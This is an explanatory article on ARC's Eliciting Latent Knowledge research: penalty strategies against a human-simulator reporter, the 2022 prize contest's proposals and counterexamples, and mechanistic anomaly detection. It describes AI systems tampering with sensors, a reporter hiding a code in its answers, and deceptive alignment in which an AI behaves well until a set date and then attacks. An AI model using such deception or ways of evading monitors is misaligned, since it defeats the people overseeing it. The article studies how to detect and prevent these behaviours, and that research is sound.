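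The simplest penalty is on the reporter's complexity. Many standard techniques impose one, for example by penalizing the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. The human simulator must contain the whole human model of the world, while the direct translator only needs to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor, which seems much simpler. A builder can increase the translator's advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as which places contain diamonds. The translator then needs only a few concepts, but the simulator still needs nearly all of the human model.

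The breaker replies by making the predictor bigger. Some notation that Christiano and colleagues don't use makes the reply easier to follow. Let N be the number of variables in the predictor's Bayes net. Let h be the human simulator's penalty, which depends only on the human model, and let t(N) be the direct translator's penalty, which may grow with N. The penalty favours the direct translator only while

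t(N) < h.

In an invented example, h is 50,000 and t(N) is N divided by 100.

| Variables in the predictor (N) | Translator's penalty, t(N) | Simulator's penalty, h | Favoured reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 50,000 | Direct translator |
| 5 million | 50,000 | 50,000 | Neither |
| 50 million | 500,000 | 50,000 | Human simulator |

If the builder found a way to double the simulator's penalty, the crossover would move from 5 million variables to 10 million, and the breaker would describe a predictor with 11 million. To win in the worst case, the builder must either make the simulator's penalty grow with the predictor at least as fast as the translator's does, or show that the translator's penalty stops growing before it reaches h.

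Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life to support the non-obvious claim that the translator has to get larger. In their example, people see only counts of living cells but infer moving objects. To answer questions about an object, the translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes it up, while the simulator stores only the rules by which people expect objects to behave. An object of five cells takes little space to store. If everyday objects consisted of a million cells each, the translator's patterns would be far longer, but a human rule such as "it moves diagonally" would stay the same length.

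This shows that the crossover can happen, but only under favourable assumptions. A million-cell pattern with a lot of repetition has a short description, so the translator's description length grows in proportion to the number of cells only if the patterns are too irregular to compress. Christiano and colleagues also give a physical example, in which a reporter has to count the people in a room using a predictor that reasons about solid objects, then molecules, then atoms, then fields. They say that the example isn't very realistic and that the progression can't continue forever, because the physical world has only finite complexity.

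### Penalties on time

A penalty on computation time gives the builder a better chance. The human simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even a simple question, while the direct translator may only have to look something up. With a predictor of ten trillion variables, even looking things up could be slow, so at first the same counterexample seems to apply.

But the amount of computation the simulator needs is no longer fixed. It has to infer what happened from the video as well as it can, and harder scenes require more inference. The predictor has already done the inference in its own terms, and the translator can reuse the results. The amount of computation this saves might grow along with the predictor, which is what the builder needs.

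The breaker replies that the training scenes may not demand much inference. If the simulator can answer all of them with a modest, fixed amount of work, then h is constant again and a large enough predictor defeats the penalty. Adding difficult scenes does not guarantee success, because the difficulty has to affect only the simulator. A scene that depends on an unbroken cipher, for example, would be too hard for both reporters.

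Christiano and colleagues don't know how to produce suitable scenes, but they can't rule out that such scenes exist. They write that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the ones before it. They would also accept a partial success. If direct translation merely saved time as one step in a larger computation, the reporter that training finds would contain a direct translator, which someone might be able to extract.

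An online essay, *Musings on the Speed Prior*, is more pessimistic. It argues that the main problem is that direct translation has to beat every other way of saving time, not just the human simulator. If the penalty on time is strong enough, the reporter that scores best is a lookup table of the training answers, which is almost instant but useless for any other question. To prevent this, the builder has to penalise complexity substantially as well, but a complexity penalty on its own favours the human simulator once the predictor is large. The builder therefore has to balance the two penalties, and nobody has shown that a suitable balance exists for every predictor.

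The next strategy penalises reporters that rely on variables the predictor computes late. The predictor produces the forecast video last and must have computed the diamond's location earlier, so a reporter that needs the video to locate the diamond is suspicious. The builder therefore penalises the reporter for all the computation that produced the variables it reads. The penalty also covers the reporter's own computation, since otherwise it could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work without penalty.

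Suppose a predictor works through events in 100 equal steps. At step 30 a robber takes the diamond and puts up a screen with a picture of it, and at step 80 the screen tears in view of the camera. The direct translator can answer "no, the diamond is gone" after 30 steps. The human simulator's answer depends on whether viewers will see any sign of the theft, so it can't answer until at least step 80.

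In the breaker's revised story, the robber disables the camera at step 10 so that it will always show the diamond, and decides at step 30 whether to steal it. After step 10, nobody can know whether the diamond will be stolen, but viewers are already certain to think it is safe. A bad reporter could look for a proof that either the diamond will be in the room or people will believe that it is, and stop as soon as it finds one. It would answer "yes" after 10 steps, well before the direct translator could answer.

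Finding this shortcut takes computation, so it is worthwhile only when further steps of the predictor would take a lot more. This counterexample therefore also depends on the size of the predictor. But the bad reporter is no longer a plain human simulator. It searches partly for evidence that the diamond is really there, so the penalty has moved it some way towards direct translation.

### Tying the reporter to its predictor

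The direct translator resembles a dictionary for one particular language. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. With a slightly different predictor, the same check would give nonsense. The human simulator reads only the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. The builder can use this difference by adding a penalty of

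log(number of predictors with which the reporter works well),

where "works well" means, roughly, that its answers look plausible to a person who sees the forecast video.

The logarithm comes from measuring information in bits. Describing a reporter that works with very few predictors also reveals a lot about the predictor. If the reporter works with 1,024 predictors, identifying the real one takes only 10 more bits, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. Christiano and colleagues propose an algorithm that avoids counting predictors one by one. It searches for the simplest alternative predictor that is consistent with the reporter and measures how much simpler it is than the real one.

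The breaker's counterexample is a human simulator that has memorised the predictor. It compares the predictor it receives with the memorised one, answers as a human simulator if they match, and otherwise produces nonsense. It works with exactly one predictor, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The comparison also takes little time, since the reporter can check one randomly chosen part of the predictor before each answer.

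Memorising makes the reporter longer, so the outcome depends on how long a description the predictor needs. In the invented example below, the total is the reporter's length plus the logarithm, both in bits.

| Reporter | Length | Predictors it works with | Logarithm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 50 | 1,024 | 10 | 60 |
| Human simulator | 30 | About 34 billion | 35 | 65 |
| Memorising simulator, predictor takes 40 bits to describe | 70 | 1 | 0 | 70 |
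| Memorising simulator, predictor takes 15 bits to describe | 45 | 1 | 0 | 45 |

With the new penalty, the translator beats the ordinary simulator. It also beats the memorising simulator if the predictor takes 40 bits to describe, but not if the predictor takes 15.

The breaker therefore needs a predictor that is simple to describe but has so many variables that direct translation is long and slow. A model of low-level physics seems to fit, because it applies the same short laws to an enormous number of atoms. But Christiano and colleagues note that a good predictor must also specify how the atoms are likely to be arranged at the start. This specification includes everything the predictor knows about human psychology, so it cannot be short. They still don't expect the strategy to work, but they say the question isn't completely settled.

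### Checking answers against each other

The last penalty applies to reporters that give inconsistent answers about different scenes. Two scenes might be almost identical, except that the tampering is visible in one and hidden in the other. A reporter that mentions the tampering only when it is visible looks like a human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a subtler sign. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. With ordinary actions, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping him and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing looks wrong. Some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt nearby locations and, through them, the camera. The predictor accounts for this, so it assigns these plans a 49 per cent chance of tampering. People notice the memory access but don't see why it matters,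 so they still estimate 1 per cent. The predictor therefore gives the diamond a 50 per cent chance of looking safe, while people would expect 2 per cent.

The human simulator starts from the predictor's 50 per cent probability that the diamond will look safe and divides it according to human assumptions. People think tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations for a safe-looking diamond, so the simulator assigns 25 per cent to each. It also reports that the two happen together less than 1 per cent of the time, because once one of them has explained the picture there is no need to suppose the other. If they were independent, they would coincide about 6 per cent of the time. The direct translator reports probabilities of 49 per cent and 1 per cent, with no connection between the two events. Training can therefore penalise the simulator for the unexplained negative correlation.

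This penalty should make cheating harder, because a bad reporter that doesn't know which scenes the overseers will compare has to keep its answers consistent across an enormous number of them. Christiano and colleagues point to a result in the theory of computation, which shows that a questioner with limited computing power can check far more claims by questioning two powerful witnesses who can't communicate than by questioning one. A single witness can work out the most convincing story, but two separated witnesses have to give matching stories without either knowing what the other was asked.

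The breaker's reporter starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for correlations that would reveal it, and changes the answers to cancel them. To know which way to change them, it must find where people's expectations are mistaken. That seems to require running the enormous predictor on many scenes, so the computation the simulator needs would grow with N, as the builder hopes.

The breaker suggests that a smaller model might be enough to reveal people's mistakes. If this intermediate model were twice the size of the human model, and the predictor a trillion times its size, the reporter could run the intermediate model many times and still use much less computation than direct translation would. The simulator's computation would then depend only on the human and intermediate models, so a bigger predictor would defeat the penalty after all.

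Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, and people usually need a preference for simple explanations to choose between consistent stories. But they call their argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some check gives the direct translator a large advantage.

### What was still standing

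Christiano and colleagues at first thought the fundamental difficulty was finding any training loss that favours the direct translator. By the end of these rounds, they thought several penalties could deal with the simplest human simulator, and they were no longer sure that the problem contained a fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones. They differed about the prospects. Christiano saw perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year.

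Christiano and colleagues based their optimism mainly on combining strategies. Penalties on computation time, use of late variables and inconsistency might together force a bad reporter to do direct translation as part of its work, as the reporter with the shortcut partly does. People could then use imitative generalization to learn the direct translator and the shortcuts as separate pieces, and discard the shortcuts. They thought it plausible, though less than 50 per cent likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for this to work.

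Another idea was to specify a few facts about a concept and let the computer find whatever in the predictor satisfies them. If the predictor reasons about quarks, people might say that diamond is some arrangement of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly, and comes from the earth's mantle. Such a description could be much shorter than a complete translation. But someone would have to describe the facts in a way that a human simulator couldn't also satisfy.

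Christiano and colleagues were most excited by their vaguest idea, which was for training to take account of the *reason* a reporter's answers are consistent. The direct translator's answers are consistent because they reflect structure inside the predictor, while the human simulator's are consistent largely because it searches for stories that people find consistent. Training that took account of this difference might separate the two. But Christiano and colleagues had no definition of a reason, and ARC later spent years looking for one.

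### Is "make the predictor bigger" one objection or a general result?

The breaker relies on a very large predictor in all five rounds on penalties. A critic could say that this is one objection repeated without limit, because the breaker can answer any advantage the builder finds by choosing a larger predictor. The critic could also say that nobody has measured either of the quantities being compared. In the invented example with a crossover at 5 million variables, the counterexample would apply to a real predictor with 50 million variables but not to one with 1 million. Under ARC's rules, a builder who raised the crossover a thousandfold would still lose the round, even if nobody ever built a predictor close to that size.

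The reply can also be read as a general result: a penalty cannot work in the worst case if it grows without limit for the translator but not for the simulator. Builders can check a new penalty against this condition before working out its details, as Christiano and colleagues did. They hoped that hard inference and consistency checks would help because both might make the simulator's penalty grow. The outside proposals fit this reading to some extent. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* groups the main families of proposals by the counterexamples to them and notes that most proposals explored approaches ARC had already considered, although ARC did the grouping itself.

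The strongest evidence for the general result is that the breaker's reply works better against some penalties than others, whereas an empty objection would have defeated them all with equal ease. The reply easily defeats a penalty on complexity, where the simulator's penalty is fixed. Against the penalty on working with many predictors, it requires a predictor that is both enormous and simple. It is weakest against penalties on time and inconsistency, where the simulator's penalty may grow, and those are the cases in which Christiano and colleagues doubted their own counterexamples.

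The conditional claim is therefore progress, but it leaves open whether its condition holds for trained networks. Christiano and colleagues found no obvious upper limit to the resources the translator needs, which is weaker than showing that those resources keep growing. The critic is right that the reply establishes little about any actual system until somebody estimates where the crossover lies.

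The table scores each round by what remained after the counterexample to its strategy. For the second test, only proofs and worked cases count, not experiments on trained models. The third test is whether the strategy uses the guiding idea that an honest reporter only has to translate what the predictor has computed. The rounds on data contributed the one claim that others have since proved, but they used the guiding idea less than the penalties did.

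| Strategy | 1. New claim that remains | 2. Borne out since? | 3. Follows from the guiding idea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator labels her own tricky plans | Better labels can be matched by simulating a better-informed labeller | Yes, in the general theorem of Friedl and colleagues | Partly: it rewards translation but works only through the labels |
| AI-assisted science | Gradient descent may learn more cheaply than people can | No | No: it teaches people instead of reading the predictor |
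| People adopt the best model | A model can forecast well without human concepts | No | Partly: it gives people the model's knowledge but not a translation |
| Penalty on complexity | The penalty fails if only the translator's cost keeps growing | Partly, in ARC's own Game of Life case | Yes |
| Penalty on computation time | Reusing the predictor's inference may give the translator a lasting advantage | Open | Yes |
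| Penalty on late variables | What people will believe can be settled before what is true | Only in ARC's own example | Yes |
| Penalty on working with many predictors | A translator's parameters can also help describe the predictor | Only in principle | Yes |
| Penalty on inconsistency | Simulated human inference can leave telltale correlations | Only in ARC's own example | Partly: it also depends on what people find suspicious |

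## The 2022 prize contest and its proposals

In January and February 2022, ARC invited anyone to play the builder, while its own researchers remained the breakers. ARC could then test whether the counterexamples in the 2021 report also defeated other people's strategies.

### Terms and totals

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy. An entry that didn't solve ELK could still win $5,000 if it handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that the breaker would need to add something new to the test case. ARC reserved the $50,000 prize for an idea it hadn't considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. It also paid for good ideas it had already had, because one of its main aims was to help people understand the problem well enough to work on it.

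The contest terms listed nine features of the world that a strategy had to handle all at once. Most, such as a predictor far larger than the human model, came from the 2021 report. Three concerned tampering that looks normal to people, that no later action can reveal, and that has nothing recognisably in common with tampering people could detect. Entrants could also argue that some of the features were impossible or contradicted each other.

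The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 early proposals from 25 people, 8 of whom won a total of $70,000. Sam Marks won the largest prize, $20,000. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he was on ARC's board. Over the whole contest, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Nobody won $50,000, but ARC gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

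### More sensors and more experiments

In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano restated strategies that David Dalrymple (known online as Davidad), Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell had proposed before the contest began. He thought they relied on the hope that some further sensor or experiment would expose tampering, and that hidden tampering would resemble visible tampering.

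One idea was to install extra sensors that the predictor is not trained to forecast, and to show their readings to the labellers. Christiano replied that the human simulator could forecast those readings too. Forecasting them takes little extra computation if the AI can easily work out where the sensors are.

Another idea was to train a model to forecast any sensor's reading from a description, so that people could consult thousands of sensors that nobody had built. But every sensor described in the training data exists. When the model can detect that a described sensor doesn't exist, it may treat the description as evidence of tampering with the data, instead of forecasting what the sensor would have shown.

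People could also ask a second AI for an experiment that would reveal past tampering. But the experiment might itself tamper with the equipment and make an untouched vault look suspicious. The builder could answer that exposing old tampering should take fewer steps than tampering from scratch, so a vault should be treated as suspicious only if a short experiment makes it look wrong.

Christiano's counterexample is an AI that can spend 10N + 100 steps on tampering that takes N steps to undo. With N = 10, the AI tampers for 200 steps and people can expose the tampering in 10. With N = 250, it tampers for 2,600 steps and exposing the tampering takes 250, which is more than the 200 steps a simple attack from scratch takes. The vault with the most tampering then looks safer than an untouched one. Christiano's figures stop at N = 100, which is too small to show this if a simple attack takes 200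 steps.

Christiano offered a counterexample to the hope that hidden tampering resembles visible tampering. He described an AI that first commits itself to its next 50,000 actions by installing a device that cuts power to its motors if it departs from them. Changing one action to see whether the tampering becomes visible then just switches the AI off. Christiano claimed only that such failures are possible and did not estimate how likely they are.

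### How ARC grouped the entries

The Alignment Research Center sorted about 90 per cent of the contest entries into families by the counterexamples that defeated them. The table lists the main families.

| Strategy | Highest award | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | Honourable mention | The human simulator uses that state to choose at random among the worlds that fit the video |
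| Penalise reporters that would help another model predict people | Honourable mention | Training finds a human simulator so scrambled that no other model can make use of it |
| Reward answers that are useful to another AI | Prize | The reporter hides a code in its answers |
| Require similar answers about similar situations | Prize | A small change in the predictor's state may represent a large change in the world |
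| Let the reporter read only a few parts of the predictor | Prize | Fewer parts may be enough to show what people will believe than to show what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | Prize | The compressed version records what people would believe |
| Change the predictor's state to alter one answer, then check the others | Prize | The reporter treats a change in one particular place as an instruction to imagine a different world |
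| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Prize | A stronger predictor adds a completely new way of predicting, and simulating people is the cheapest way to cover it |
| Let the predictor hand over some of its work to a model of human reasoning | Prize | The predictor describes a fictional world in which that model has to do an unrelated calculation |

Some smaller groups of proposals failed for simpler reasons. Training many reporters and requiring them to agree helps only if some of them are already honest. Training on a series of increasingly careful human judges may produce a reporter that imitates a judge slightly more careful than the last one in the series, and that judge could still miss some tampering.

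### Answers that are useful to another AI

ARC credited 28 people or teams with prize-level entries, and 16 of them proposed some version of this strategy. Usually the builder trains an auxiliary model to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, and rewards the reporter when the guesses are good. In *ELK contest submission*, Varma, Kumar and Victoria Krakovna instead make the predictor rely on the reporter's answers for its own forecasts. In both versions, the human simulator should do badly because its answers leave out any tampering that people can't see.

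The breaker replies that a reporter can convey information without telling the truth. If there are eight ways to phrase "yes", the choice among them carries three bits. The builder can prevent this by allowing only "yes" and "no". But the reporter can still make up answers to questions that people are unsure about, because no label contradicts those answers.

Suppose there are 20 such questions, unrelated to each other, and the true answer to each is "yes" 90 per cent of the time. Since an honest answer is usually the expected one, it carries on average only

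0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.

Twenty honest answers therefore carry about 9.4 bits. A reporter that ignores the questions and uses "yes" and "no" as a code, each equally often, can send 20 bits, so training would reward the code over honest answers. ARC gave entries that failed in this way only an honourable mention.

The better entries also required the answers to be consistent with each other, so the reporter could not invent each one separately. It would have to hide its message in its choice of a complete, believable story. ARC was not sure the reporter could do this in general but could imagine cases where it could. For example, the answers might include facts about the dark side of the moon that nothing else in the story depends on.

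A builder could drop irrelevant questions like these. But if people think tampering is possible, the video also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether anyone tampered, and the reporter can use those facts for its code. ARC called this a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption" and awarded prizes to the entries that forced it to make such an assumption.

### Similar answers about similar situations

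Marks's entry used a different weakness of the human simulator. Suppose a robber hides the theft by raising a screen that shows a film of the diamond. He makes ten attempts, and the screen takes one second to go up on the first and half as long on each one after that. By the tenth, it goes up in about two thousandths of a second, entirely between two frames of the camera.

The vault hardly changes between the ninth and tenth attempts, so the direct translator gives almost the same answer for both. The human simulator reports the diamond gone in the first nine attempts and safe in the tenth. A builder can therefore look for pairs of scenes where the predictor's internal states are very close, and penalise the reporter if its answers differ a lot.

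In the breaker's counterexample, the predictor describes the world in sentences. Adding the word "not" to one of them barely changes the predictor's internal state, but it can change whether the vault contains a diamond. The direct translator then has to change its answer, while the human simulator doesn't if the video looks the same either way. The penalty therefore falls on the direct translator instead of the human simulator it was meant to rule out.

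The builder might then train the predictor to represent the world more smoothly. But the world itself is not always smooth, since a slight change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change the ball's position a few seconds later. ARC had found no definition of smoothness under which the direct translator reliably does better, but it had not proved that none exists.

### Did any entry escape?

Every family of proposals has a counterexample, but some of the counterexamples are weak. The one against compression requires a compressor that works out what people would believe about every possible world and then encodes the result efficiently. ARC admitted that this might take too much computation and that compression seems to make a bad reporter's job harder. It expected a real compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

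One entrant argued after the results came out that ARC had never answered his or her proposal. The entrant wanted to train a model to generate the predictor's internal state, z, from a question Q and an answer A. To answer a new question, people would try each possible answer and choose the one for which

P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A)

is largest. Suppose "yes" has a prior probability of 90 per cent, but the observed state is 50 times as probable if the answer is "no". Then "no" wins by 0.1 × 50 = 5 to 0.9. The entrant hoped that training would favour honesty, because going straight from the word "diamond" to a representation of a diamond takes less work than finding every scene that people would mistake for one.

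ARC had grouped this proposal with the entries that hidden codes defeat. After a long exchange, it offered a different counterexample, in which the model assumes that the given answer is correct until it generates signs of tampering, then drops the assumption. ARC thought this counterexample would probably work but said it wasn't yet a formal description. The entrant objected but later withdrew the objection. This proposal came closest to surviving ARC's counterexamples.

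In the contest, the breaker sometimes did the patching. When an entry survived the known counterexamples, ARC added another unfavourable feature to the imagined world. ARC's rules allow this, but the added assumption resembles the dust cloud in Lakatos's story unless there is independent reason to believe it. The features also have to be possible together, and under the contest terms, it was up to the builder to show that they weren't.

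### Was the convergence independent?

The Alignment Research Center wrote that the proposals overlapped with its own ideas and converged more than it had expected. This could mean that the counterexamples mark a real obstacle that people with different approaches keep running into.

The entrants were not very independent, though. They all started from the same report, with its worked strategies and its list of things to avoid. Karnofsky and Carl Shulman, both credited with prize-level entries, had discussed the report with the Alignment Research Center (ARC) before it came out, as the acknowledgements in ARC's announcement show. The entrants also converged only on proposals, since ARC supplied the counterexamples to each group of proposals.

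Many of the failures also depend on the same premise. The breaker adds a random choice, a code or some scrambling to a human simulator, and the result still needs less computation than the direct translator only if direct translation needs far more to begin with. ARC's own rounds led to the conditional claim that a penalty fails if the computation needed by the translator keeps growing while that needed by the simulator does not. The contest gives this claim some support, because the same reasoning also worked against strategies from outside ARC. But the terms told entrants to assume that translation could require arbitrarily large amounts of computation, so the contest could not test that assumption.

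ARC awarded prizes to proposals that it thought handled all of the older counterexamples. It acknowledged making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. ARC later ran a prize for a mathematical problem about filling in missing entries in a table of numbers. According to ARC's *Matrix completion prize results*, the main lesson was that such problems are hard and that ARC was probably not overlooking a simple solution. The ELK contest supports a similar conclusion less firmly, because nobody had an exact definition of success.

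It is harder to find an idea from the contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) went on to use. ARC wrote that several entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, but didn't identify them. The next post on ARC's blog announced a paper on the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until an argument connects them. The paper continued work on a question from the 2021 report, why a reporter's answers agree, which none of the main families of contest proposals had taken up. In *ELK Shard Theory*, Mini and Bousfield extended the idea of training a series of reporters, but they too were outside ARC.

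The contest may have contributed more through the people it attracted than through the proposals it received. Jacob Hilton won prizes in the first round and later wrote the 2024 paper on backdoor defence with Christiano and others.

### What participants thought of it

One entrant's account supports that view. The entrant, who had recently moved to Berkeley, wrote in a review under the Alignment Research Center's announcement that most of ELK's value for them came from seeing the builder–breaker method in action. Many junior researchers used the problem to find out whether theoretical work suited them, and some attended weekend retreats about it. The entrant guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500. A friend of the entrant who came to Berkeley to work on the problem later joined the AI company Anthropic.

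The same reviewer complained that readers were unsure how a solution would fit into a wider plan for aligning AI, and that the attention on ELK may have reduced independent thinking. The reviewer was also unconvinced by ARC's reasons for demanding a worst-case solution and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of failure. Under that ranking, an entry that ARC defeated with an improbable counterexample might still have been worth developing.

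Another reviewer considered the report one of the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the AI safety community. This reviewer thought the problem was still open and valued the attention on it, partly because people got a better sense of how quickly such research progresses. A third gave up after a few pages and recommended Christiano's earlier post on his methodology instead.

Some people found the exercise unproductive as research. One critic called it a rabbit hole that lets people feel they are making progress, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent AI could get around any constraint. That objection would apply equally to every alignment method, so it reveals little about this one. Karnofsky spent 20 to 30 hours on his proposals and came away understanding the report well enough to criticise its details, but without a solution he was excited about.

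## Mechanistic anomaly detection as a new route to the problem

From late 2022, ARC planned to explain why the predictor forecasts a safe diamond in situations that people trust, instead of training an honest reporter directly. It would then raise an alarm whenever that explanation didn't cover a new forecast of a safe diamond. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano traces this plan to the 2021 report's idea of examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. ARC had moved almost all of its work to that idea over the previous year.

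In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu, who developed the plan with Christiano, compared it to quality control. A factory that can't define a bad widget can still measure its widgets and hold back any that differ a lot from the average. A *mechanistic* anomaly detector flags an input when the model reaches its output in an unusual way, whether or not the input itself is unusual.

### From a safe diamond to an alarm

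People begin with a trusted set of situations in which the diamond looks safe on camera and really is safe. The predictor forecasts these situations well, so it often produces images of a diamond. This output is very specific, because each image is a pattern of millions of pixels, the cameras agree with each other, and the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next.

The next step is to explain this regularity. ARC wants an explanation in terms of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its inputs. Saying that training rewarded the predictor for matching real footage is not enough, because that would be true however the predictor worked. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, so the image stays the same as long as the arrangement does.

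An algorithm then checks whether this explanation covers a new forecast. Suppose a robber will swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image still won't change, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom replica fails the check. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a large disturbance happened to leave an identical arrangement. ARC suggests that if a robber's action left the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we could reasonably say he hadn't stolen it.

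This plan takes away the human simulator's advantage, because training no longer rewards a reporter for giving the answers people expect. People only have to supply situations in which no tampering occurred. The answer they get is narrower, though, because the algorithm can only detect whether the diamond looks safe for the usual reason, not what happened to it.

A realistic explanation has many parts, and one of them may be tampering, since the predictor may give tampering a small probability even in trusted situations. Nobody has labelled the parts as good or bad. ARC therefore picks a small number ε, larger than the total probability of all the bad reasons. In the simplest case there are N separate reasons with probabilities p₁ to p_N, and a set of reasons is "plausibly good" if its probabilities add up to at least

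(1 − ε) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N).

The algorithm raises the alarm if any plausibly good set fails to explain the new case.

In an invented example, the diamond looks safe because nobody touches it in 90 per cent of cases, because a lock holds in 9.99 per cent, and because of a camera fault in 0.01 per cent. If ε is 0.1 per cent, a plausibly good set of reasons can leave out the camera fault, because the other two reasons cover 99.99 per cent of cases, but it can't leave out the lock. A new case in which the lock holds then passes, while a new camera fault raises the alarm.

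ARC hoped that the same check would catch deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training only because it expects this to serve some other goal later. Xu imagined an AI that tests each day whether it is still before day 50, and attacks people once it isn't. If training ends on day 40, any explanation of the AI's good behaviour must include the step that this test always comes out true, and that step fails on day 50. But ARC's check might also flag an AI trained only on earlier dates just because it reads that the year is 2024.

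### A glider in place of a diamond

The Game of Life, the grid of live and dead cells from the 2021 report, is an example where every step is visible. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. In ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, scientists see only two sensors, A and B, 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1 per cent of steps. If they were unrelated, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 per cent of steps, but the scientists see this happen on 0.01 per cent, a hundred times as often.

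A model trained to reproduce the readings internally fills a large grid at random, with one cell in ten alive, and runs the game for 1,000 steps. The simplest argument about this computation treats all cells as independent, which implies no connection between the sensors. A better argument adds a chain of events. Each position has about a 0.004 per cent chance of starting with a glider, the squares ahead of it are probably empty, and the rules then take it past A and, 100 steps later, past B. This raises the estimate to 0.004 per cent, which is still less than half the observed rate, partly because the argument leaves out gliders that form later in the game.

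The scientists can also use this argument to detect gliders without knowing what a glider looks like. When the sensors next show the pattern, a program checks whether the five cells appeared and whether anything got in their way.

Other objects may occasionally cause the same readings. Suppose gliders account for 99.99 per cent of the correlation and "acorns", small patterns that grow for a long time, account for the rest. In 2021 ARC hoped that the simplest argument covering most cases would leave out the acorns. By 2022 it doubted that this would always work and preferred the cautious rule from the diamond example. If the scientists require an argument to explain 99.9 per cent of the correlation, an argument that leaves out acorns is enough, so every acorn is flagged as an anomaly.

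The cautious rule has a loophole that could let the algorithm flag any new case. Every new case has some property that is rare in the trusted data, such as a particular combination of live cells. If the algorithm can split the glider argument into one part for grids with that property and another for grids without it, it can drop the first part and flag the case. ARC hoped to prevent this by allowing the algorithm to remove only parts that were already in the original argument, but had not shown that this would work.

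Glider guns, patterns that emit one glider after another, pose a more serious problem. Their gliders are genuine, but the detector flags them because the argument assumes that gliders form at random when the game starts. In the vault, it would flag a clever new defence just as it would flag tampering. ARC accepted that a detector with this fault might be useful but wouldn't solve ELK.

Its proposed remedy uses two instruments, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is there, both respond to it, however the AI protected it. A tamperer has to fool each one. The algorithm looks for an explanation that accounts for the instruments' agreement in the trusted data and for each reading in the new case, but not for their agreement in the new case. If it finds one, it raises the alarm.

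Xu illustrated this with five levers that cost $1 each to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes one sensor show a diamond, and the fifth does the same to the other. A planner that optimizes only for the sensor readings will spend $2 on tampering instead of $3 on the wall. The proposed check catches the tampering because an explanation can include the effects of levers four and five separately without combining them. The wall passes the check even if nobody has built one before. An explanation of either sensor's reading has to mention that the wall kept the diamond in place, and it must already include the fact that a diamond affects both sensors in order to account for the trusted data.

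The remedy requires an odd kind of reasoning, in which an explanation can predict that each sensor shows a diamond without predicting that both sensors do. It is also unclear what a correlation means in a single case. ARC thought it could make sense of this for one restricted kind of argument, and put the remedy aside until it understood explanations better.

### Three tasks and a forecast

To carry out the plan, ARC set itself three tasks:

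1. Define exactly what counts as an explanation.
2. Find explanations of a network's important behaviours that are specific enough to separate real safety from tampering.
3. Check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens because of a given explanation.

ARC was developing heuristic arguments, which give estimates without proving them, to define explanations. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC expected "significant progress" within six months on defining explanations and checking instances, though not a complete solution. It called finding explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk because it had no simple intuitive reason to think the task was feasible.

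ARC had a partial argument that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. If an explanation needs no more parameters than the network itself (175 billion for the language model GPT-3), a computer might search for the explanation while it trains the network, using a similar amount of computation. The Game of Life shows that an explanation can be larger than the model it explains. The game's rules fit into perhaps 200 bits, but some regularity might depend on a pattern of 250 cells. Still, a pattern can cause a regularity only if it appears often enough in the simulation, so a search about as large as the simulation should find it. ARC had no clear counterexample to the general claim, but no strong argument for it either.

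ARC also considered the objection that it was playing a "shell game", moving the hard part of alignment into the search for explanations. It replied that a search with an exact measure of success would improve on a problem that people can't state properly. This is a good reply if ARC can define explanations and show how to use them.

In July 2023, at the end of the six months, Xu described progress as about average after a rough first quarter. ARC had an exact problem statement for one restricted class of circuits and a clearer idea of the hard cases in anomaly detection. He now thought the hardest part was defining explanations so that a computer could find them. He thought it most likely that none of this would work, and gave the plan a one in seven chance of working roughly as intended within about five years.

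### Can two mechanisms always be told apart?

The plan depends on an efficient way to distinguish two clearly different mechanisms that produce the same result. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, ARC played the breaker against this assumption, and its best test case came from number theory.

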